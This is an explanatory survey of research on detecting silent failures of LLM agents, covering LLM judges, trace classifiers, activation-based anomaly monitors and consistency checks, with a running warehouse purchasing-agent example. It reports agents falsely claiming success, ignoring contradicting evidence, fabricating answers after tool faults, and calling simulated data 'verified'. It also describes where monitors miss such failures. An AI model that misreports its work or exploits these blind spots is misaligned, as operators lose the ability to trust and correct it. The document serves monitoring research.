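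The final comparison covers all the steps, including those whose faults nobody foresaw. It remains necessary however reliable the network becomes, because the file can also be damaged elsewhere. In general, only the application at the two ends has the information needed to tell whether a result is correct, so only the application can fully confirm it.

Saltzer and colleagues described a network at their own university, M.I.T., that used checksums on each hop between gateways, the computers that pass data from one local network to the next. Programmers assumed that this kept the data safe. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once per million while copying data inside its own memory, where no checksum protected them. The errors damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

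Delivery receipts have the same weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt for every message it delivered, but these receipts were of little use to applications. Applications needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, which only that program could provide. Similarly, the purchasing agent's HTTP status 200 confirms that the stock service handled a request, but not that warehouse B holds 400 units.

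The file transfer is easier to check than the purchasing agent's run in one respect, because computer A has the original file. But if that file was already wrong when A computed its checksum, the comparison still succeeds and B receives the same errors. The purchasing agent has no original to compare against. The nearest equivalent is the shelf in warehouse B, so an end-to-end check would mean counting the units there or using a record that depends on such a count.

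Intermediate checks are still useful. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, so catching losses early avoids many repeated transfers. Likewise, a harness that rejects malformed tool results can prevent many failed runs, even though a well-formed result may still be false.

### Logs that contain some evidence

The two-worlds argument applies in full only when good and failed runs produce the same logs equally often. Small changes to a tool can make the logs differ. If the stock service listed the filters it had applied, the log would show that "warehouse" was missing. This would not help with the two ledgers, where the filter works but the stock record is wrong. Even without such a list, if the agent also queried warehouse C and got 400 again, the log would contain a clue.

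The amount of evidence in real logs varies with the task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) mapped the states agents pass through in successful and failed runs. Successful runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, used 9 of 25 states, while failed runs used all 25. A simple rule that flagged highly repetitive runs had 95.6% precision. On tau2-bench, where agents work through a restricted set of API calls, the maps of successful and failed runs had identical structure, and only the frequencies of the steps differed.

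A trace without an obvious mistake may still contain weak clues. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) studied solutions to school maths problems written by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. A detector that compared each solution only with itself and the question still reached an AUROC of 0.741. It did badly when the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan, flagging 12% of those solutions compared with 18.3% of the correct ones. Hegde attributes this to limits in the evidence the detector extracted, and does not present it as proof that no detector could do better.

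A monitor can also miss evidence that is in the log. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, an agent had written a program to play Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. One of the program's own checks tested whether touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers changed the game so that divers swam away from the submarine. The program never touched a diver again, so this check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, but the program's checks raised no alarm. A separate monitor, built from records of 20 normal episodes, raised an alarm in all ten episodes because the number of divers on board had stopped changing in the usual way.

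The same type of monitor missed 61% of failures in AppWorld, where programs compiled a daily report from several apps and could not observe whether the report was correct. The records may still have contained evidence of those failures. When Cao and colleagues told a coding agent that only its checks would call it back for repairs, the checks in its new programs missed none of 122 failures.

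## Can a language model reading the trace catch the failure?

Companies often use another language model, an *LLM judge*, to look for clues to failures in traces, because nobody has time to read every run. Judges can be very good at spotting a wrong step, but they are much worse at spotting failures in which every step looks right, which often happens when the agent is working from a false premise.

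### How a judge works

A judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the prompt contains the task and the agent's trace. The judge has to look for errors and inconsistencies, explain its reasoning, and finish with TRUE if the agent completed the task or FALSE if it didn't. With other prompts, the judge also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, so the operator can rank the runs and decide how many to review.

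A language model judge can look for contradictions in the trace, such as a count that is 30 in a tool result but 400 in the agent's reasoning. It can also compare the request with the actions, and notice that the user asked about warehouse B but the agent queried warehouse D. It can use general knowledge to spot impossible values, such as a warehouse holding minus 12 units.

How well a language model judge detects these failures depends on which parts of the run it receives. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly, then inserts one fault at a time. For four of the six types of fault, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on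 the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often because it received the same text for both, so it could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

The same model did far better when it was given all the steps and told to check each one, flagging all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it rarely checked the reply. When the script added an invented claim to the reply, such as that it had also cancelled a subscription, the model flagged only 9 of 50 runs.

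A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its 99% detection rate would have looked excellent in a test without correct runs.

Faults were also harder to catch in real runs than in scripted ones. When a language model handled 60 requests at the same desk, a rule checker found faults in 13 runs, and the step-checking prompt flagged 6 of those 13. All of Mohammadi's inserted faults are mistakes by the agent, and most of them broke a written procedure that the judge had been given, but a false premise doesn't break any procedure.

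### Judging false successes

Advani tested judges on a harder problem, the false successes described in the first section. The main collection has 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and by this measure 1,730 runs failed.

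Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and statements such as "I cannot" or an announced transfer to a human counted as admissions of failure. Advani labeled the 616 runs with only claims as false successes and the 753 with only admissions as honest failures. The remaining 361 had both or neither. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

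The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. These agents write "success" or "fail" into a status field, so the labels don't depend on wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had claimed success. We can probably infer little about current agents from that figure, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Advani also had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they reported a status.

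Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs, each using five different prompts. Three of the models also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, which the agent never had. The table shows how well the judges ranked false successes above genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge with every prompt.

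| What the judge received | AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUROC of the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.576 | 0.478 to 0.573 |
| Trace without the last message | 0.640 | 0.521 to 0.554 |
| Full trace and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 to 0.538 |
| Only user requests, tool calls and results | 0.605 | 0.479 to 0.550 |
| Full trace, to review turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 to 0.535 |
| Full trace and the task specification | 0.632 | 0.528 to 0.529 |

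No judge scored above 0.65, and many scored close to what guessing would achieve. Each score is based on about 200 runs, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

On AppWorld the best AUROC was only 0.537, but that test is hard to interpret. The judges saw the agent's calls but not the results. All 200 sampled runs had failed, and the AUROC measured whether a judge gave higher failure scores to runs that claimed success than to runs that admitted failure. The prompt, however, asked whether the agent had completed its task. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with the same confidence, would score 0.5.

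It is also unclear how many of these failures involved a false premise. The purchasing agent's report, "Stock is sufficient, no order placed", contains none of Advani's phrases, so Advani would have counted the run among the 361 that are neither false successes nor honest failures.

### Word counts against judges

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs. The tau2-bench classifier used the words and two-word phrases in the agent's last message, and the AppWorld classifier used the agent's calls and pairs of consecutive calls. On tasks not in the training data, they reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95, respectively. A neural language model with 184 million parameters did no better. The tau2-bench classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

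The 0.95 is less useful than it looks, because the AppWorld classifier also compared failed runs with other failed runs. It could distinguish claimed successes from admitted failures using the calls, but an operator can read that in the status field. The test doesn't measure how well the classifier identifies false claims of success, which is what the operator needs to know.

The tau2-bench classifier compared false successes with genuine ones. Every false success contains a claim phrase by definition, but a genuine success doesn't have to, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise claims. Advani checked this on a random split of the runs. Removing the 30 most informative features lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier trained on everything except the last message still reached 0.924, so the signal isn't confined to a few phrases. It would be more convincing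 to compare false successes only with genuine successes that end in a similar claim.

The classifier may also have learned which requests are difficult. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores each one by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, even though it cannot distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task.

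A classifier tested on new tasks can't score well by memorising particular ones, but it can still learn that, say, refunds go wrong more often than address changes. That would help a company decide which requests to review, but it wouldn't show which of two refund runs went wrong.

Advani's most striking practical result is that flagging 10% of runs catches 72% of false successes with the classifier and only 13% with the best judge. The published figures suggest that this comparison isn't fair. The number of false successes among the flagged runs gives the base rate of each test:

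base rate = share flagged × precision / detection rate

- For the classifier, this is 10% × 50% / 72%, or about 7%.
- For the judge, it is 10% × 58% / 13%, or about 45%.

The judge was evidently tested on a sample with a far higher share of false successes than the classifier's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can catch only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and by that measure the classifier still does better, but by less than the 72% and 13% suggest.

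A company would also need labelled failures to train such a classifier. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on the shop's runs, or the other way round, the AUROC fell to 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the AUROC rose to 0.79–0.83. The company would first have to find those false successes in some other way.

### Why judges miss them

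Advani attributes the judges' failure to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs that ended with a claim of success than to runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the true outcome. In AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message, judges seemed to treat long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

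Confident language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message improved the AUROC of four of the five judges but didn't make any of them good at detecting failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the opposite mistake when they gave a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model 660 runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The model called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores reached an AUROC of only 0.433. In that benchmark, success depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one.

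A low score may therefore reflect a poor judge or a trace with too little evidence, and as *CatchBench* (2026) points out, the score doesn't show which. A newer experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) inserted 13 types of failure into runs of a personal assistant and paired each faulty run with a correct one. The judges used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than any of Advani's. One judge, given the full trace, flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the correct ones. Another flagged 74% and 7%.

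These averages hide two types of failure that the judges could not detect. In one, the agent tried to save a change but the stored data stayed the same. The two judges flagged *fewer* of the faulty runs than of the correct ones, by 20 and 10 percentage points. In the other, the agent's claims conflicted with the stored data, and the judges again flagged fewer of the faulty runs, by 94 and 27 points. A verifier that could also query the stored data flagged more of the faulty runs than of the correct ones for both types, by 100 and 90 points. Better models seem to have made judges better at finding evidence, but for these two types of failure the decisive evidence is outside the trace.

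### When the customer can check

In tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. They made up roughly 10% of all airline and shop runs, compared with 0.4% of telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system instead of relying on the agent's word.

This may have helped because a customer who answers that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent another turn, so a false claim is less likely to be the last message. But there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. Advani therefore treats the contrast as an observation, not proof of a cause.

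The purchasing agent has no such customer, since nobody involved in the run can look at the shelf in warehouse B.

### Evidence that nobody used

A judge would be more useful if failed runs often contained evidence the agents had overlooked. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Almost all of the runs were attempts to answer research questions.

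In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence reached an agent that did nothing about it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

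Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged something in 29 runs, and agents responded to a problem in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong information. After replanning, the agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief, and the same problem returned in another form. A judge that only raises an alarm would have the same weakness unless someone also corrects the agent's false belief.

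Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught 74% of the failures. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge to measure its detection rate. The estimate is Claude's judgment from the traces, with a separate instance annotating each one, and the paper gives no figure for agreement with human annotators. Human labels already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, which allows a partial check. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of those runs.

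The 72% is hard to use because all 95 runs had failed. Successful runs may also contain statements that seem to contradict what the agent believed, and the false-alarm rate can't be calculated without knowing how often they do. Evidence is also much easier to recognise once a reader knows that the run went wrong.

The figure probably overstates how well a judge could detect false premises. In 75 of the 95 runs, the agent made the original mistake by choosing badly despite adequate information, inventing a fact or misreading a result. Another 8 runs went wrong when one agent passed work to another. Only 12 began with a defective task description, a faulty tool or a problem in an outside system. Those 12 are the closest matches to the purchasing agent case, but the paper doesn't report how many of them contained contradicting evidence.

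### Comparing the query with the request

Some mismatches are easier to catch with ordinary code than with a judge. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) applies this idea to agents that answer questions by querying a database. Suppose an analyst asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. An agent may write a query that runs without errors but computes total revenue instead of the average per customer, or includes trial accounts, and it may still name the right region by luck.

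They say a trace has *integrity* if the recorded computation is complete enough to check and run again, matches what the user asked for, and supports the final answer. Their checker breaks the query into its parts, such as filters, joins (which combine tables), grouping and totals, and compares them with those of a correct reference query. They tried it on 100 questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and three prompts. Of the 66 correct answers across the three prompts, 35 came from a query that failed the check.

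The share for each prompt is very uncertain because there were so few correct answers. For the simplest prompt it was 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 77%. The checker also rejects some valid queries because it can't always detect that two differently written queries are equivalent, so not all of the 35 cases are wrong computations.

A live request has no reference query. Dutta and Moharir propose that the agent first write an *execution contract*, a short structured record of the tables, filters and calculations it intends to use. A program can then check that the query matches the contract and that every field in it exists.

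If the program checks the purchasing agent's query against the documentation, it will miss the error, because the documentation lists "warehouse" as a filter. Checking against the fields that the stock service accepts would expose it. Neither check would help with the two ledgers that missed the same deliveries, because the query there is correct. As Dutta and Moharir state, a valid trace doesn't guarantee that the underlying data are complete.

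Comparing the executed call with the request can also reveal errors that a judge of final answers misses. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) changed one value in an agent's first tool call before the call ran, for example from London to Manchester. The share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when measured by a program that checked the calls and the answer against the request. It rose by only 2.5 percentage points when measured by three LLM judges, which compared the final answer with a short description of the task. The program worked because all the requests came from 38 known templates. Free-form requests would be much harder to convert into exact expected calls.

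Code can also compare the answer with the tool results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents tools that sometimes failed. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs where a tool was set to return only part of the data without an error message, and in 15.3% of runs where access to a file was denied. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model decide whether each answer was made up, but its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and only 46 wrong ones. They replaced it with code that looks for the answer's figures in the tool results and recalculates totals. Together with a second model that supervised the agent after errors, the code cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of all runs with a fault.

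One of their examples shows the limit of such a check. A tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Recalculating the total from the rows in the trace gives $32,000 again, because the agent added correctly. Its mistake was assuming that it had all the rows.

### Which false premises are within reach

A language model reading the trace can detect a false premise if the trace contains something that conflicts with it, or if the model already has information that does. The table applies these conditions to the kinds of false premise described so far.

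| False premise | What could expose it | Can a trace reader catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A search result names a former chancellor as the current one | The judge's own knowledge | Yes, if that knowledge is newer and correct |
| The agent uses Monday's stock count on Friday | A date stored with the count | Yes, if the harness recorded the date |
| The agent treats half a table as the whole | A total number of rows in the tool result | Yes, if the tool returns that number |
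| The service ignores the filter and returns the total for all warehouses | The same total in reply to a query about another warehouse | Only if the agent happened to make that query |
| Both ledgers missed the same deliveries | A count of the shelf | No |
| The manager wrote "warehouse B" but meant D | The manager | No, unless other messages mention D |
| A thief altered the stock count | A count of the shelf | No, if the altered figure is plausible |

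A "yes" means only that the trace contains evidence of the failure. Judges may still overlook it, as Wang and colleagues' agents did, or raise so many false alarms that nobody acts on the real ones. The most direct measurement is for the ignored filter. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, a judge without extra queries barely reduced wrong answers.

Whether a judge can catch some of these failures depends on what the harness and the tools record. Adding the date of each stored fact and the total number of rows to the trace takes little effort and gives the judge something to compare. More detail about the agent's own steps would not reveal the missing deliveries or the manager's slip.

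## Can anomaly detection catch it?

*Anomaly detection* flags runs that differ from earlier ones, whereas an LLM judge checks a run for mistakes. It can use measurements that a judge would ignore or never receive, such as the time a run takes or the model's internal activations. It is good at detecting agents that loop, stray from the task or give up. Most false premises cause none of these behaviors, so anomaly detection can usually catch a false premise only if it leads to an action that is unusual in its context.

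### Reference, distance and threshold

Most methods follow the same recipe:

1. Collect a *reference* set of runs that went well.
2. Describe each run in numbers, such as its count of steps, and work out what is typical.
3. Score a new run by its distance from what is typical.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold so that this share of the good runs lies beyond it.

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent has 200 good runs, with a mean of 6 steps and a standard deviation of 2. A run of 12 steps is three standard deviations from the mean. If the company accepts false alarms on 5% of good runs, it sets the threshold so that 10 of the 200 lie beyond it. New good runs will trigger false alarms at about the same rate as long as they resemble the old ones. The company can't choose the detection rate, because that depends on how different the failed runs are from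 the good ones.

Unlike Advani's classifiers, the recipe needs no examples of failures. But someone has to know that the reference runs went well, and a company can exclude only the failures it has discovered. If the stock service has ignored the filter since the first day, every reference run contains the error, and the first run with a correct count might look unusual.

### Steps, time and text

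The easiest thing to measure is the shape of a run: how many steps it took, which tools it called and how long it lasted. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested this on two systems in which several agents share the work. One system answered questions about the stock market with three agents and nine tools, and the other researched and wrote texts with nine agents and six tools. The researchers varied the user's request, the language model and the quality of the instructions, and collected 4,725 runs of the stock market system and 894 of the writing system. (The paper gives the larger total as 4,275, but its class counts add up to 4,725.)

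They described each run by 16 features covering token use, time, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and the model. The table shows how often three methods correctly labelled a run as normal or anomalous.

| Method | What it learns from | Stock market | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD, a boundary around normal runs | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
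| K-means clustering | Unlabelled runs | 85.3% | 83.0% |

Labeling every run anomalous would have scored 62% and 64%, so the methods work. SVDD, which follows the approach described above, scored almost as high as XGBoost without training on any examples of failures.

These figures depend heavily on what counted as an anomaly. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it left the path an annotator expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. Features that count steps and tool calls measure nearly the same things, and they were among the most informative. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock market test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short and took a wrong path without a loop or an error.

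The paper lists tools that silently return unexpected results as a type of failure, but its labels don't cover them. The purchasing agent calls the stock service once, takes the expected path and triggers no error. Its run is therefore normal under the labeling rules, and SVDD would have learned from it as an example of a good run.

False results can change the pattern of tool calls in a run if the agent becomes suspicious. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents often made more tool calls when results were false, especially with the code executor. A monitor could look for these extra calls, but an agent that receives a false but plausible stock count has no reason to make any.

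A detector can also measure the wording of a run. In an earlier paper, *Trajectory Guard* (2026), Advani turned the text of each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings over the run. Standard outlier detectors did poorly on these averages because averaging hid the odd step among the normal ones. Their F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number up to 1, was below 0.70. A model trained to match tasks with suitable runs reached about 0.82, though training on one trace format hurt its results on others. The purchasing agent would pass this test too, because a question about warehouse B's stock suits its task.

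### Measuring the model's activations

Naagarajan and Streif compared several of these measurements with the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They recorded the activations of the final layer just before each action. For Llama-3.1-8B, the agent in their main test, that gives a list *h*ₜ of 4,096 numbers for step *t*. The distance of a step from normal is

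*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − *μ*) / *σ*‖ / √*d*

Here *μ* and *σ* list the mean and standard deviation of each number over the steps of successful runs, and *d* is the length of each list. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If a model had only four numbers, and they differed from their means by 1, −1, 2 and 0 standard deviations, the distance would be √(6/4), or about 1.22. A typical step in the reference scores about 1. A run's score is the highest score among its steps.

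The main test used the 660 tau-bench runs described in the previous section, of which 64 succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif built the reference from the 64 successful runs, leaving out whichever run they were scoring.

| Measurement | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.708 to 0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652 to 0.777 |
| Repeated calls and text | 0.670 | 0.592 to 0.750 |
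| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564 to 0.723 |
| Tool sequences not found in good runs | 0.619 | 0.565 to 0.670 |
| Similarity to the text of good runs | 0.551 | 0.480 to 0.624 |

Activations gave the best results, but part of their advantage came from transcript length, since a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. Correcting for length lowered the AUROC to 0.679. Length itself is not a reliable sign of failure, because failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the shop tasks.

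The performance of text similarity depended on which model wrote the customer's messages. In a comparison on smaller sets of runs, its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with Qwen2.5-32B, while the AUROC for activations barely changed. A text monitor that works on test conversations may therefore fail with real customers.

Even with the best results measured, people would still have to check many false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif calculated the precision of a detector that combined activations, text and tool errors and had a 10% false-alarm rate. Of the runs it flags, 25% would be real failures if 5% of all runs fail, and 6% would be if 1% fail. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

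Performance fell on failures without any surface signal. This test took 73 failures in which no tool had reported an error from a separate pool of runs and compared them with 62 successes. The AUROC for activations was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is probably better than guessing, but not by much. Text similarity reached 0.582, with an interval that includes 0.5. Since the pool was different, the drop from 0.787 isn't a clean measure of how much the tool errors had helped.

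### Giving up and being misled

Most of the failures in this study were unfinished tasks. Naagarajan and Streif checked after each step of a failed run whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. The agent had made the goal unreachable in only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%). In the others, it stopped while the task was still possible, often by handing the customer to a human. Such failures are common with a small model that completes fewer than one in ten of its tasks.

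An agent about to give up is doing something different from one about to book a flight, so its activations plausibly differ too. Searching for phrases typical of giving up reached an AUROC of only 0.594, so the activations must carry more information than the wording of the hand-off, though that information may still be mostly about giving up.

The purchasing agent's failure would also count as unfinished by this test, since somebody could still place the order. But the agent didn't give up; it compared 400 with 100 and made the same routine decision it makes when the count is correct. By the two-worlds argument, the agent's activations can't reveal a false count either, because the model computes them from the same text whether the count is true or false.

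Naagarajan and Streif also tested confident wrong answers, which look more like false-premise failures because the agent finishes its task. On school maths problems, detection from activations had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 across four models. But these were the models' own mistakes, and a model may process a problem differently when it is about to get it wrong. An agent given a false stock count may show no such difference, because the false count doesn't make its reasoning any harder.

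Activations aren't always the best signal, even for an agent's own mistakes. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained classifiers on the activations of three models to recognise wrong tool calls. In ordinary use, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70, while a simpler measure, the model's average uncertainty about each token in the call, reached 0.72 to 0.80. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that the classifiers did no better. Like the classifiers, the simpler measure can miss false premises, because an agent can be quite certain about a call that rests on a wrong count.

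The reference may also contain undiscovered failures. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference, and the AUROC for activations stayed at about 0.84 to 0.85. They explain that most steps in a failed run are normal. The result is reassuring for a company with a few unnoticed failures among its good runs, but it doesn't cover a fault like the ignored filter, where every run in the reference may have the same error.

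### Ordinary objects in an odd scene

Robotics researchers have studied a related problem. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) use the term *semantic anomaly* for a situation whose parts are all familiar but whose combination is not. In one example, a Tesla drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The car correctly detected the lights, but they were switched off and being transported. In another, a picture of a stop sign on a billboard made a car brake. Distance from normal is a poor guide here because traffic lights, trucks, billboards and stop signs all appear on normal roads.

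Elhafsi and colleagues instead used a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to check whether the scene made sense. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of items such as "traffic light on a truck", and the model reasoned about whether anything on the list could cause the car to make a mistake. They tested this in a driving simulator with 50 anomalies and compared it with two conventional monitors. One measured the uncertainty of the car's own object detector, and the other measured how much an image differed from normal images.

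| Monitor | Odd scenes flagged | False alarms | Detector errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Detector's uncertainty | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Distance from normal images | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The 92% is somewhat generous because an anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, whereas the researchers counted false alarms separately for each observation. Much of the remaining error came from faulty scene descriptions. With perfect descriptions, the language model flagged all 50 anomalies and had a false-alarm rate of 8%.

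The right half of the table is more relevant to false premises. It covers ordinary scenes in which the car's object detector sometimes made mistakes, such as misclassifying an object. The language model flagged only 9% of these mistakes, and it raised an alarm more often when the detector was right. It was checking whether the scene made sense, and a scene can make sense even if the car has misread it. The detector's uncertainty was a much better indicator of its mistakes, but the stock service doesn't include a measure of uncertainty when it reports 400.

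Newer models have made this kind of check more accurate. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) used models that process images directly, and had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather before it judged the whole scene. They used this method to label thousands of real driving images, then trained a small model on labelled images. The small model detected 90.8% of anomalies and was right on 93.8% of a balanced test set, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A model produced the initial test labels and two people then reviewed and corrected them, so these scores may be somewhat higher than they would be with independent labels.

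An operator can't tell from an unusual scene alone whether the car did the right thing. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign pictured on a billboard but should not drive over a fire hose at a fire. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore evaluated the action together with the scene. A model was given a video up to a point before the outcome and predicted whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compared this prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the method was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a model that evaluated the whole video in one step. It detected 77% of wrong actions instead of 54%, but its false-alarm rate was 12% instead of 7%.

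In a variant with nearly the same overall accuracy, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to a harmless object, but only 19 of 40 in which it failed to react to a real hazard. The clips came from just 15 families of scenarios, so these rates may not carry over to real roads. Still, the purchasing agent also failed by not acting, which is the kind of failure the monitor missed more often.

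A language model could make the same kind of check on an agent's run. A count of 400 units in warehouse B is a semantic anomaly if B has room for only 250, because each number is ordinary but they can't both be right. The same count would make sense if B had room for 1,000.

### Asking the same model ten times

Another way to look for trouble is to check whether the model gives the same answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of this. The model answers a question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

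SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

The sum runs over the groups, and *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*. In the simplest version, this is the share of the ten answers in that group. One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of the ten answers named G12C and four named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67. If all ten agreed, it would be 0.

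Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy based on exact wording, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, reached 0.691. Farquhar and colleagues left out the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. They therefore didn't test what happens when a model answers from a false document or tool result. They also state that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

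A false premise tends to produce the same wrong answer each time. If the purchasing agent decides ten times from a false count of 400, it will choose not to order every time, and the semantic entropy will be 0. It would also be 0 if the count were correct. All ten samples start from the same text, so their agreement shows only that the text leads to one conclusion.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for questions that models answered without tools. The researchers separated wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from wrong answers that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. These low scores are almost inevitable, because the researchers selected the repeated errors for their consistency, so the effect of model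 size is more informative. Varying errors became rarer in larger models, but repeated errors did not.

Reasoning seems to make agreement between a model's answers less of a safeguard when the model is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a maths test, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so voting among several answers remained about as useful overall.

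False information can even increase a model's certainty. *LODESTAR* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered the same question ten times, each time with a different retrieved passage. The model was most certain when given a misleading passage, even compared with the passage that supported the correct answer. A monitor that selected the most certain answer would have chosen the wrong one. This is a single example with very small differences in entropy, but it resembles a false tool result more closely than the tests without documents do.

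Using a different model for the extra samples can help if the error comes from the first model. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. A different model wouldn't help with the purchasing agent, since any competent model given a count of 400 will conclude that no order is needed.

### When the action looks out of place

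Anomaly detection is more useful when the monitor compares the agent's action with what usually happens in that situation. A count may look normal even when the decision based on it looks unusual. Card companies do something similar when they score payments for fraud.

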